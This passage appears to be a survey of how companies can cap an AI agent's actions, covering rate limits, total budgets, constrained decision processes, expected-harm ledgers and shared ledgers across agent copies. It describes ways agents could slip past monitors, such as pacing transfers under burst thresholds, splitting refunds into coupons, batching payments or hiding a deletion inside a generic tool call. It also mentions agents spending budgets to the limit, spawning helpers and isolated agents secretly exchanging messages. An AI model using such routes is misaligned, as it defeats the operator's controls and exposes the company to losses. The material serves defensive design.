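Counting older actions less toward a limit makes sense when the harm wears off between actions. It works poorly for financial losses, because a company that lost $200 last month is still $200 poorer.

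The monitoring system that Lin and colleagues tested uses a score that fades with each step the agent takes, not with time. At each step, the system multiplies the old average by *β* and adds 1 − *β* times the new risk estimate. If every action has an estimated risk of 0.1, the average can never exceed 0.1, no matter how many actions the agent takes or how quickly it takes them. The agent could also dilute one risky step with many harmless ones. The system has some protection against this because it bases each new estimate on a summary of the run so far, so the estimates may rise as trouble builds up. It also averages the most recent estimates separately to catch brief increases. But both averages will miss a slow build-up that the summary doesn't capture.

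Other recent designs also stop counting older steps. *FinHarness* (2026), a monitor for finance agents, lets a session's risk score decay and uses the last five scores to decide whether a cheaper or a more advanced model should judge the next step. A risky step therefore stops affecting that decision after five more steps.

*ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, raises its risk rating if an agent calls one tool 10 times in five seconds or 20 times in a minute, or makes 60 calls of any kind in a minute. Operators can change these defaults, which are sensible for catching sudden bursts. But an agent that transfers $200 every ten seconds calls the payment tool only six times a minute, so it could send $100,000 in 83 minutes without triggering any of the three rules. The monitor also counts recent high-risk events, so it might catch the transfers if the operator classified them as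 high-risk, but it discards events older than a set limit.

Du and colleagues propose a monitor that handles a slow series of actions better when a rule covers their total. It keeps a running total for each cumulative rule, updates it after every allowed action and checks whether the next action would exceed the limit.

### Limiting changes to computer systems

Rate limits are better suited to repeated restarts than to payments. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, software for running programs across many servers. Each agent and session has a budget for how many changes it can make in a given period, as well as budgets for tool calls, computing and spending. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces these budgets, so they don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

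Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a service whose real problem is a failing database. A gateway limits how quickly the agent can act, and a separate budget limits the changes it can make to any one service. A circuit breaker stops the agent and calls in a person after repeated failed repairs, repeated refusals by the gateway, or a change that doesn't improve the original problem.

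The paper reports no measurements of how well the breaker works, but simple arithmetic shows its benefit. If each restart causes two minutes of downtime, an agent allowed five restarts an hour could keep the service offline for four hours a day. If the breaker opened after three restarts had failed to fix the problem, it would limit the downtime to six minutes. If it kept count of failures from previous days, it would also stop an agent that restarted the service only once a day and so never reached the hourly limit.

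## Limits on how many times an agent may act in total

Any rate limit above zero allows an unlimited loss if the agent runs for long enough, so a company that wants to cap its loss also needs a total limit. A total limit is easy to set when the company can count what it wants to limit, such as transfers. But the company may care more about the money it loses to forged invoices, and nobody can tell in advance which invoices are forged. A promise to keep losses within a budget could then mean that they stay within it on average, in nearly every run, or always.

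### Three guarantees

Let *C* be the total cost of a run and *B* the budget. An average guarantee keeps the mean of *C* over many runs at or below *B*. A chance guarantee keeps *C* within *B* in all but a small share *δ* of runs. An anytime guarantee keeps the running total within *B* at every moment of every run.

Suppose an agent costs the company nothing in nine runs out of ten and $10,000 in the other. Its average cost per run is 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000, so it meets an average budget of $1,000 even though one run in ten costs ten times that amount.

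| Guarantee | Condition | Does this agent meet a budget of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean of *C* is at most *B* | Yes |
| Chance | *C* is at most *B* with probability at least 1 − *δ* | Only if *δ* is 10% or more |
| Anytime | Running total never exceeds *B* | No |

An average guarantee permits nothing worse than this at the same scale. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality limits the chance that *C* reaches *k* times the budget to at most 1/*k*. A tenfold overrun therefore happens in at most 10% of runs, and a hundredfold overrun in at most 1%.

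A chance guarantee limits how often the agent overspends but not by how much. An agent that stays within $1,000 in 99% of runs and loses $1 million in the rest meets a chance guarantee with *δ* = 1%, although it loses at least $10,000 per run on average.

An average guarantee makes most sense for a company with many independent runs. Over 1,000 runs of the agent in the table, the company would expect to lose $1 million, and about 95% of the time it would lose between $810,000 and $1.19 million. But if the runs share a flaw, all 1,000 could fail together and lose the company $10 million.

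The words "at every moment" matter only if some costs are negative. For example, an agent with a budget of $5,000 might send $6,000 and then receive a $2,000 refund. It would finish within budget, but the account might have run out of money before the refund arrived.

### Constrained decision processes

Researchers usually study these guarantees with a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The chance of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action. The constrained version also gives each action a cost and limits the total cost. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find the policy that gets the most reward within the limit.

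Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the limit and describe a limit on the average total as one of the most popular. Part of its appeal is that average cost has the same mathematical form as average reward, so a developer can multiply the cost by a weight, subtract the result from the reward and train the agent as usual. If the average cost is still too high, the developer raises the weight. But the weight stays the same during a run whose cost is already too high, so low-cost runs can offset very high-cost ones.

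Anyone who borrows these methods should also check whether they discount later costs. Wachi and colleagues multiply the cost at step *t* by *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is below 1. The chance guarantee in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) does the same over an infinite run. With *γ* at 0.99, the thousandth $200 transfer counts for less than a cent. The discounted total never exceeds 200/(1 − 0.99) = $20,000, however many transfers the payments agent makes, so a discounted budget of $20,000 would never stop it.

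### Why the agent has to know what it has spent

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of why the current state isn't enough to choose the best action. An agent can go left or right. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the run. If the agent may do at most five units of damage, its best policy is to go left five times and then right.

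An agent that sees only its current state can't follow this policy, because that state looks the same every time. If it has any chance of going left, it might do so a sixth time. Its only safe policy is to go right immediately and earn nothing.

An average limit of 5 units of damage would let this agent go left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its damage would average 5 units, but it would do no damage in 17% of runs, more than 5 units in 33% and more than 20 in 2%. When Castellano and colleagues simulated the example, damage varied widely under average limits but was always exactly 5 units under a strict limit when the agent tracked how much damage it had done.

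Their remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state. If *K* is the amount left and *D* is the damage from the latest action, the new amount is *K* − *D*. The agent doesn't need the rest of its history to follow the best policy. Without this number, it can't tell how much damage it may still do, like the self-torturer with amnesia.

*Saute RL* (2022) uses the same idea and shows that if developers vary the starting budget at random during training, the agent can then work with whatever budget an operator chooses. The method doesn't prevent the agent from exceeding its budget while it is still learning, so training would have to take place in a simulation.

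When an agent is trained across many budgets, a low overall rate of exceeding them can also hide frequent failures on small budgets. Suppose 90% of an agent's runs have large budgets, which it never exceeds, and the rest have small budgets, which it exceeds half the time. Its overall rate is only 5%. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) avoids this by limiting the chance of exceeding the budget separately for each starting budget.

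The remaining budget must also cover any later costs that an action makes unavoidable. Suppose the payments agent has $300 left and is about to pay a $150 deposit that commits the company to another $200 on delivery. The deposit is within the budget, but the full order would exceed it by $50. Castellano and colleagues work out the smallest budget that makes each action safe, assuming that every later step has the most damaging possible outcome and that the agent makes the best choices it can. For this deposit, that budget would be $350.

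The calculation requires a list of the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Finding rare outcomes still takes many trials. By the paper's formula, a model with 10 states, 5 actions and outcomes as rare as 1 in 10,000 would need about 99,000 trials of each action in each state for 95% confidence.

### Staying within budget at every moment

McMahan and Zhu (2024) studied the strictest guarantee in detail in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and showed that a policy designed for an average or chance guarantee can exceed an anytime budget by any amount. Giving such a policy a smaller budget might prevent this, but can make the agent far less useful than it needs to be.

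They turn the problem into one without a limit, in four steps:

1. Replace each state with a pair that consists of the state and the amount the agent has spent.
2. In each pair, allow only actions whose highest possible cost would keep the total within budget.
3. Start from zero spending and list every pair the agent could reach through allowed actions.
4. Use any standard method to find the policy that earns the most reward among those pairs.

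The second step is the most important for an operator. If the agent always has an action that uses none of the budget, such as stopping, this check alone keeps the total within budget. The payments agent always has such an action as long as no transfer commits the company to another. An agent halfway through moving a database may not, because stopping there could do more harm than finishing.

Making the best use of a budget is much harder than keeping within it. Suppose the agent has $300 left and three invoices that offer discounts for early payment. One is for $180 and saves $8, and the other two are for $150 and save $6 each. An agent that takes the largest discount first saves $8 and can't afford another invoice. Paying the two smaller ones would save $12. With 50 invoices, there are about a quadrillion combinations of invoices to consider.

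This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under an anytime limit is at least as hard. With two or more limits, which can include a minimum the agent must achieve, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard.

The difficulty depends partly on how finely the ledger records costs. A $5,000 budget tracked in whole dollars has only 5,001 possible totals, which a computer can easily handle. For finer measurements, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of *ε*/*H*, where *H* is the number of steps. Rounding understates the cost of each step by less than *ε*/*H*, so it understates the cost of the whole run by less than *ε*. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy under the budget *B*, but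 may spend up to *B* + *ε*.

For 25 transfers and an *ε* of $50, the rounding unit is $2, so the plan would record a $199 transfer as $198. The actual total could then reach $5,050. To keep it below $5,000, the company can plan with a budget of $4,950, although this may mean leaving out a useful payment. The company has no reason to round costs in the ledger that enforces the limit, because exact amounts are easy to add up.

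In tests on knapsack-like problems, the exact method took about a minute with 15 steps. The approximation took 2 seconds with 100 steps when it was allowed to exceed the budget by up to 10%.

A later paper, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024), presents an efficient method that keeps strictly to the budget and gives up a little reward instead. It handles one average or anytime limit, but not a chance limit or several limits together. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covers those cases too by again allowing a small overspend. Its example is a vehicle with an anytime limit on fuel, an average limit on carbon dioxide and a chance limit on wear.

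*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) notes that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of limits. A ledger for one limit of 25 actions has 26 possible values, while ledgers for five such limits have about 12 million combinations. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) shows that when agents affect one another, finding policies that keep within budget can be NP-hard, even with two agents whose interests are directly opposed.

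Most of these methods need a list of the agent's possible states and of how much of the limit each action might use up. Nobody can write that list for a language model that reads email and browses the web. A company can still enforce a total limit on such an agent, but it can't expect the agent to use its allowed actions in the best way.

### A ledger of expected harm

The company could deduct each transfer's expected loss from a fixed budget instead of counting transfers. With the earlier risks of 1 in 1,000 for a new supplier and 1 in 1,000,000 for an established one, a $200 transfer has an expected loss of 20 cents if the supplier is new and 0.02 cents if it is established. A budget of $5 would allow 25 such transfers to new suppliers or 25,000 to established ones.

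*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system for agents that can include a ledger like this. Before each action, the system estimates the chance that the action is wrong and how severe the consequences would be. It then carries out the action directly, checks it, tries it in a sandbox or asks a person. With the ledger switched on, each action carried out directly adds to a running total, usually by the estimated chance multiplied by the estimated severity. If an action would take the total above the budget *B*, the system checks it or seeks approval instead.

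The average total harm from these direct actions is at most *B*, provided no charge is too low. Let *X*ₜ be the harm from direct action *t* and *r*ₜ its charge. The proof assumes that, given everything the system knows before the action, the average of *X*ₜ is at most *r*ₜ. Then

average of Σ*X*ₜ ≤ average of Σ*r*ₜ ≤ *B*.

The first inequality holds even if the actions depend on one another, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. The second holds because the ledger caps the charges at *B*.

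This guarantee limits only the average loss, so a single run can still lose much more than *B*. For the payments agent with a $5 budget, the chance of losing $200 or more is at most 2.5% by Markov's inequality.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20-step runs, comparing versions that used the same amount of computing. Adding the ledger raised the share of runs with a seriously harmful action from 7.02% to 11.82%. Once the ledger was full, the system used checks on low-risk actions late in the run, when they could prevent little harm. The version with the ledger also sent about half as many actions to a person for approval, which may explain some of the difference.

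The assumption behind the proof also failed on 54% of the actions that the system carried out directly, where the true expected harm was higher than the charge. An estimate that is right on average will often be too low for a particular action. Harm from direct actions exceeded the budget by 10% at one setting and 2% at another. Actions that the system had checked or sent for approval caused about half of all the harm, and the ledger didn't cover them.

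Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires a true upper bound on the expected harm of every action, and they leave the ledger out of their default design. The experiment is good evidence against using a ledger to decide which actions to check, but it is weaker evidence about using one as a final safeguard, because small risks have little time to accumulate in runs of 20 actions. The researchers also assumed how well each kind of check works instead of measuring it.

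A company could be safer by using deliberately pessimistic risk estimates to decide how much to deduct from the budget. Bengio and colleagues, for example, propose using the highest risk under any plausible theory. The budget would then run out sooner.

### Runs with no planned end

A total limit on risk eventually stops any agent whose risk per action stays the same, which is a serious problem if the agent is supposed to keep working indefinitely. Suppose the company accepts at most a 1% chance that the agent ever pays a forged invoice. If each transfer carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, the risks add up to 1% after 100 transfers, so an agent that makes one transfer every ten seconds must stop after about 17 minutes.

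Mathematically, the company can divide a finite budget among infinitely many actions. If *δ* is the total risk it accepts, it can allow action *t* a risk of

6*δ*/(π²*t*²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these shares add up to exactly *δ*. But they shrink very quickly. For a *δ* of 1%:

| Transfer | Highest risk allowed | Share of the budget left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 164 | 39% |
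| 10 | 1 in 16,000 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 164 million | 0.06% |

The agent would reach its thousandth transfer in less than three hours, and that transfer would have to be a million times safer than the first. The company would need almost 500 million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it was this safe. The company could choose shares that shrink more slowly at first, but the shares in any infinite series with a finite total must eventually shrink towards zero.

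The agent's own risk therefore has to keep falling. The agent can lower it by asking for help with unfamiliar decisions and learning from the answers. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter design an idealised agent that plans for the worst case among the theories of the world it considers plausible, and that can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. It also avoids causing unprecedented events, with a probability as close to 100% as its designer wants.

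Like Bengio and colleagues' guarantee, this one holds only if the true theory of the world is among those the agent considers. The agent would also need far too much computation to be built, unless its theories were very simple. The guarantee covers only unprecedented events, so it wouldn't stop the payments agent from repeating small overpayments that already appear in the company's records.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that faces some chance of an irreversible catastrophe at every step and can ask a mentor for help. In general, unless the agent keeps asking for help at a steady rate forever, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and the agent can apply what it learns to similar cases, the share of decisions on which it needs help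 falls towards zero and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

For the payments agent, the mentor might be a clerk who reviews any invoice unlike those the agent has seen. The agent would ask for help less often if suppliers and invoices stayed much the same, but not if fraudsters kept inventing new schemes. A forgery that closely resembled a familiar invoice might never reach the clerk. The clerk also makes mistakes, and if the agent does no better than a clerk who pays one forged invoice in every 100,000, its total risk still grows without limit.

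### Budgets that renew themselves

A company might avoid stopping its agent by renewing the budget every month. But a budget that renews automatically is a rate limit. Any stretch of *k* months overlaps at most *k* + 1 calendar months, so a budget of 25 transfers a month allows at most

25(*k* + 1) = 25 + 25*k*

transfers. This is the token bucket's guarantee, with a burst allowance of 25 and a refill rate of 25 a month. The agent can send $60,000 in a calendar year.

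The same problem arises in data privacy. Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to their data or to statistics about them. A number *ε* measures the privacy loss. Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most *e*^*ε*, which is 2.7 when *ε* is 1 and about 8.9 million when *ε* is 16. Losses from separate results add up, so an organisation that publishes many statistics needs a limit on the total *ε*.

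*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) examined how Apple used this method to collect data from Mac computers. The privacy loss from each item of data was only 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total loss of up to 16 a day across four uses of the data, including emoji and new words. Because the budget was renewed every day, the permitted loss could reach 480 after 30 days. At that level the mathematical guarantee offers practically no protection, although 480 is an upper limit and not a measure of what Apple learned about anyone.

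Adding up the losses can be too cautious. If 10,000 queries each have a loss of 0.01, the losses add up to 100. But they partly cancel out, and a standard theorem shows that the total loss is at most about 6.3, except with a probability of one in a million. The theorem requires the analyst to fix the loss of each query in advance, but analysts often choose the next query and its loss after seeing earlier answers.

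In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) study analysts who make these choices as they go. A privacy filter stops the analysis before the total privacy loss exceeds a budget set at the start. A privacy odometer has no budget and gives an upper bound on the loss so far. They show that a filter can do almost as well as the standard theorem, while an odometer must sometimes give a slightly weaker bound.

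Agents also choose each action after seeing the results of earlier ones. Adding up the charges still works in that case, as long as each charge is high enough. A company that wants to use a more generous formula should check that it remains valid when the agent chooses both its actions and when to stop.

### Budgets that only a person can renew

Article 15 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, adopted in 2016, requires investment firms to control how many times an automated system applies a trading strategy. After a preset number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

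Under a similar rule, the payments agent would stop after 25 transfers and wait for a named employee to let it continue. It might still make 300 transfers in a year, as it could with a monthly budget of 25, but it could send at most $5,000 between approvals. Such a rule could also have limited the damage from Knight Capital's faulty router.

The benefit depends on whether the employee reviews the agent's payments before restarting it. An employee who restarts the agent every Monday without looking at them turns the total limit into a rate limit of 25 a week. Before each restart, the employee should check the payments since the last review and the total since the agent began.

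Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose a broader set of limits for agents that run computer networks. Each level of autonomy would have its own action budget and rules about which tools the agent may use, what evidence it needs and who or what must check its work. Their survey finds fairly strong evidence for such agents when they read data and diagnose faults, but much weaker evidence when they change systems themselves. This is a reason to keep budgets small for actions that make changes.

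### How agents may behave as the budget runs out

A limit can also change how an agent acts. In the left-or-right example, the best policy always does exactly 5 units of damage, because each unit also earns a reward. An agent trained this way will treat the limit as an amount to use up. If the limit is generous, the agent can do more harm than one that has learned to avoid damage wherever possible.

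The incentive is worse if the run ends only after the agent exceeds its budget. McMahan and Zhu criticise an earlier training method that stops the run at this point but lets the agent keep the reward it has earned, so the agent can gain by making its last action an unsafe one. A ledger that blocks any action that would exceed the budget removes this incentive.

An agent with little budget left may also hoard it. With one transfer remaining, the payments agent might delay a genuine invoice in case a more important one arrives, and the company would pay a late fee. If the budget expires at the end of the month, the agent might instead rush through ten unused transfers on the last day and pay some invoices with less checking than usual.

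A limit on the number of actions also gives an agent a reason to take larger ones. Suppose the agent usually sends $80 at a time, so 25 transfers come to $2,000. If it starts combining small invoices, it could send $200 each time and reach $5,000 without breaking the 25-transfer limit or the $200 cap on each transfer. Without that cap, the 25 transfers could add up to any amount. A company that would object to a $5,000 total should limit total dollars as well as the number of transfers.

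Pacing the budget can reduce the incentive to rush. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that keeping average total cost within budget doesn't make each action safe. It proposes a limit on the cost of each action that depends partly on the remaining budget and the remaining time. In the simplest version, the company would divide the remaining budget by the remaining time, so an agent with $1,000 left for 20 days could spend $50 a day.

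This version would block a genuine $150 invoice even though the company could afford it. It would also let an agent that had saved its money make large payments at the end, because $2,000 left for two days allows $1,000 a day. So the company would still need the $200 cap.

The company could hide from the agent how many transfers it has left, to discourage both hoarding and rushing, while software outside the agent enforces the limit. But the agent might then use its last transfer on a minor invoice without realising that an urgent one would have to wait. Before choosing, the company could test the agent with and without the count and compare the size, timing and error rate of its first five and last five transfers.

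## What is counted, and across which copies and sessions

A limit of 25 is incomplete until the company decides what to count and across how many agents. Suppose every invoice is for $200 and the agent normally pays each one with a separate call (a request to the bank's payment interface). Many banks accept batches that carry several payments in one call. An agent that sends ten payments per call can pay 250 invoices in 25 calls. If it instead splits each invoice into ten instalments of $20 and makes one call per instalment, 25 calls will pay only two and a half invoices.

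| Limit | One payment per call | Ten payments per call | Ten $20 instalments per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 calls | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500 |
| 25 payments | $5,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| 25 invoices | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $5,000 in all | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Calls are the easiest to count, but the agent chooses how much to put in each one. To count payments, the company's software has to look inside each batch. Counting invoices works in the table only because they are all the same size. An agent that can pay by instalments could settle a $10,000 invoice in 50 transfers and use only one of the 25 invoices it is allowed.

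A good unit gives the same total however the agent arranges the work. Dollars do this for payments, but a dollar limit alone would still allow 5,000 payments of $1, each of which somebody has to enter in the accounts.

### How banks deal with splitting

US banks must report large cash transactions to the government, and a customer might try to avoid a report by making several smaller deposits. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat multiple transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and the cash paid in or taken out comes to more than $10,000 in one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count together, so $6,000 deposited at one branch and $5,000 at another that day would trigger a report. A bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, adds that weekend deposits count towards the next business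 day.

A customer could still deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. Doing this to avoid the report is a separate offence called structuring. The definition in QuickCEN's *Structure (structuring)* includes transactions of any size, on any number of days and at any number of banks. Prosecutors must prove that the customer's purpose was to evade the report, according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

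A company can copy the first part of this system by adding up payments by supplier or invoice, whichever agent sends them. The offence is harder to copy because software can't easily establish an agent's purpose, and an agent might pay by instalments without trying to avoid a limit. The company would do better to use a sliding window or a total limit, so that payments split between Monday and Tuesday are counted together.

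### Weighting actions by their consequences

Dollars are less useful for comparing a payment with a deleted file or an email to a customer. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a common scale borrowed from insurance. Before an agent acts, software sorts the action into one of seven classes: reading data, adding it, changing it, destroying it, small payments, large payments and commitments to outsiders. For the riskier classes, the software estimates how much more loss the action could cause than a safe substitute chosen in advance. The substitute for deleting a database table, for example, is logging the proposed deletion. The action's charge is the estimate plus a safety margin, and the agent may act only if the charge fits within the remaining budget.

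Agents can get round charges by splitting too. In one of Chen's tests, a $500 refund had a charge of 675 and the budget was 500, so the system blocked it. Ten $50 coupons gave away the same amount, but each was small enough to carry no charge, so all ten went out. Chen's remedy adds up the amount *E* that a customer receives over a period and sets the total charge at

1.5 × (*E* − 50),

or zero if *E* is below $50. Ten coupons then cost 1.5 × 450 = 675, the same as the refund.

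With this formula alone, the agent could still issue seven coupons, for a total charge of 450, before the eighth exceeded the budget. Chen's system therefore calculates the charge for the whole bundle before releasing any of it. Presumably this works only if the system has advance information about the later coupons. An agent that decided on them one at a time might still give away $350.

Software that classifies actions also has to check what each call does. Chen hid a command to delete a database table inside a call to a general-purpose tool. When the system classified the call by its tool, it charged 230 and allowed the deletion. When it classified the call by its contents, it charged 1,000 and blocked the deletion.

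Another weakness of a single budget for every class is that a budget large enough for many small changes can also allow one destructive action. Chen recorded 360 runs in which three language models worked on a database, then replayed them with different budgets. With budgets up to 6,250, no run carried out a destructive action. At 6,500, 53% did, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947, because deleting a table used about 6,400 of the budget. A company that never wants its agent to delete a table should give deletions their own limit of zero.

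### The baseline

To measure an action's effect, the company also has to choose a baseline, which is the situation it compares the result with. Suppose an account holds $60,000 on Monday. By Friday the agent has sent 20 transfers of $200 and a colleague has spent $10,000, leaving $46,000. The agent's effect depends on the baseline:

- **The balance just before each transfer.** Each transfer changes the balance by less than 0.5%. A rule that flags changes above 1% would let the agent take the account all the way down to $20,000, because every comparison starts afresh.
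- **Monday's balance.** The account is down $14,000, so the agent gets the blame for the colleague's $10,000. If a customer had paid in $4,000 and the colleague had spent nothing, the balance would be unchanged and the agent's spending wouldn't show at all.
- **The balance if the agent had done nothing all week.** The account would hold $50,000, so the agent's effect is $4,000, which is correct.

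The last baseline is easy to work out for money but harder when other people would have acted differently without the agent. For instance, a clerk might have paid some of the same invoices.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind studied this problem in work first published in 2018. They tested penalties for side effects, which are unintended changes an agent makes while pursuing its goal, in simple simulations made of squares, called grid worlds. When the penalty was based on changes from the starting situation, the agent had a reason to interfere with other people's actions, for example by stopping someone from eating food on a conveyor belt. Basing the penalty on differences from a world in which the agent had never acted removed this incentive but created another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt could then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back, since the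 vase would have broken without the agent.

Krakovna's group and another led by Alexander Turner both used a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. But a penalty measured one step at a time can again miss a large change made in small steps.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, explains that reachability measures, such as Krakovna's, are meant to keep certain situations reachable, while Turner's measure is meant to preserve the ability to achieve goals other than the agent's own. Turner and colleagues later tested their method in SafeLife, a more complex set of simulated worlds. Osogami still considers such measures limited to relatively simple settings because they require someone to observe the state of the world.

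Chen also compares each action with an alternative at that moment, but then adds up the charges, so twenty transfers count as twenty charges. This works well for losses that add up, but less well for the 100 backup copies, because the first 99 deletions would carry almost no charge unless the estimate accounted for later ones.

### From one run to every copy

Suppose the company runs 1,000 copies of the payments agent and gives each one its own limit of 25 transfers. Together they can make 25,000 transfers and send $5 million. If each makes a transfer every ten seconds, they will finish in about four minutes. If each transfer independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying a forged invoice, the chance of paying at least one is 0.25% for a single copy and 92% for all 1,000, even though each copy keeps to its limit.

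The company could apply the limit more broadly:

| Scope | What a limit of 25 covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Transfers until the agent finishes or stops | Each new run gets another 25 |
| One user | All runs that one person starts | A person may have several accounts |
| One operator | All the company's agents | One busy agent can use up the whole budget |
| All copies of a model | Every company that uses the model | Unrelated companies compete for the same 25 |

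Payments are usually best limited per operator, because all of a company's agents draw on the same money. A limit across all copies of a model would make no sense for payments, but a count across them could still be useful. Suppose 10,000 companies each make 25 transfers with the same model, and the model pays one forged invoice in every 10,000 transfers. About 25 companies will lose money, and the rest will see nothing wrong. Only somebody who can combine the companies' reports, such as the model's developer, is likely to notice a common fault.

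Bank regulators face a similar question when one person owns several businesses. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, a ruling by the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, considers an owner of three businesses who paid the employees of all three from one account. According to FinCEN, whether a bank should add the transactions together depends on all the facts and circumstances. A company could likewise check whether its agents share an account, work towards the same goal or pass results to one another, and if they do, they should probably share a ledger.

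Agents given separate runs may still coordinate. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during an evaluation in July. A company that calculates its total risk as if its agents were independent could therefore be badly wrong. Limits on each agent would still cap the total number of actions, but not what the agents could achieve by dividing the work.

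### A ledger that several agents share

If each agent keeps its own count in memory, a restart can reset it to zero, so the company should keep the ledger in permanent storage outside the agents. It should also record each payment before sending it. If the system crashes after sending a payment but before recording it, the restarted agent is allowed one transfer too many and may even pay the same invoice again. If the system records the payment first and then crashes, at worst the budget counts one transfer that was never sent, and an employee can add it back to the budget after checking with the bank.

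Agents working at the same time can also cause a problem called a race. Suppose 24 of the 25 transfers have gone out, and all 1,000 copies check the ledger at the same moment. Each finds one transfer left and sends it. The company has now made 1,024 transfers, worth $204,800, although every copy checked the limit first.

The solution is an atomic reservation, in which the system checks the budget and deducts from it in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. Chen's framework does this in three stages:

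1. **Quote.** The system identifies the action and works out its charge.
2. **Bind.** If the budget can cover the charge, the system reserves the amount and issues a token, a signed permission for that one action.
3. **Commit.** The software that carries out actions accepts the token only if the action, the rules and the relevant data still match the quote.

The language model never holds the password to the bank or database, so it can't skip these stages by calling either one directly. In a live test on two database tasks, the system prevented all losses at a low budget in all 30 runs. Chen presents protection against races as a property of the design. The live test didn't measure it, because the system handled proposals from only one model at a time.

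Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested race conditions with three agents that shared a small budget for language model calls, measured in thousandths of a US cent. Each call cost 23 units, but the system reserved enough for a cost of up to 31.

| Method | Budget | Agents allowed to proceed | Amount spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared count, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
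| Shared count, atomic reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan turned off most of the model's randomness, so the 30 trials were nearly identical. They show how a race happens, but not how often one would happen in practice. The atomic version was also more cautious than it needed to be. It allowed only one call because two reservations of 31 come to 62, although two calls would have fitted within the budget of 60. The payments agent doesn't have this problem, since it knows the exact amount of each transfer in advance.

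Khan also built a budget tool in Rust, a programming language that can prevent a program from copying a value or using it after giving it away. A programmer who makes either mistake with a budget gets an error before the program can run. This protection works only within a single running program. For budgets shared across many machines, Khan recommends a central service that hands out portions of the budget.

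### Dividing a budget among agents

Some agents create other agents to help them. If each new agent receives a fresh limit, the total number of allowed actions can grow quickly. A payments agent limited to 25 transfers might create ten helpers, and each helper might create ten more. Together, the 111 agents could make 2,775 transfers.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, prevent this with a conservation rule. If an agent with budget *B* creates helpers with budgets *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, then

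*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ *B*.

An agent allowed 25 transfers could give its helpers 10, 8 and 5 and keep 2. It must deduct the 23 it gives away from its own allowance, or it could use them as well. Helpers must divide their allowances the same way when they create helpers of their own, so that the total never exceeds 25.

Dividing the budget avoids races because each agent draws on its own share. But if five agents have five transfers each and only one is busy, that agent will stop at its sixth invoice while the other 20 transfers go unused. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% of the budget as a reserve and returning each agent's unused share when it finishes. Even so, dividing 25 transfers among 1,000 copies would leave at least 975 with none, so a shared ledger would suit them better.

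Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, each handled by three AI agents acting as researcher, analyst and report writer. They found no violations of the rule, although one agent used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the system stopped it. The system counted a call's tokens only after the call finished, so it could refuse the next call but not interrupt one already running. Reserving a call's largest possible cost before it starts, as Khan does, can prevent such an overrun if the estimate is high enough.

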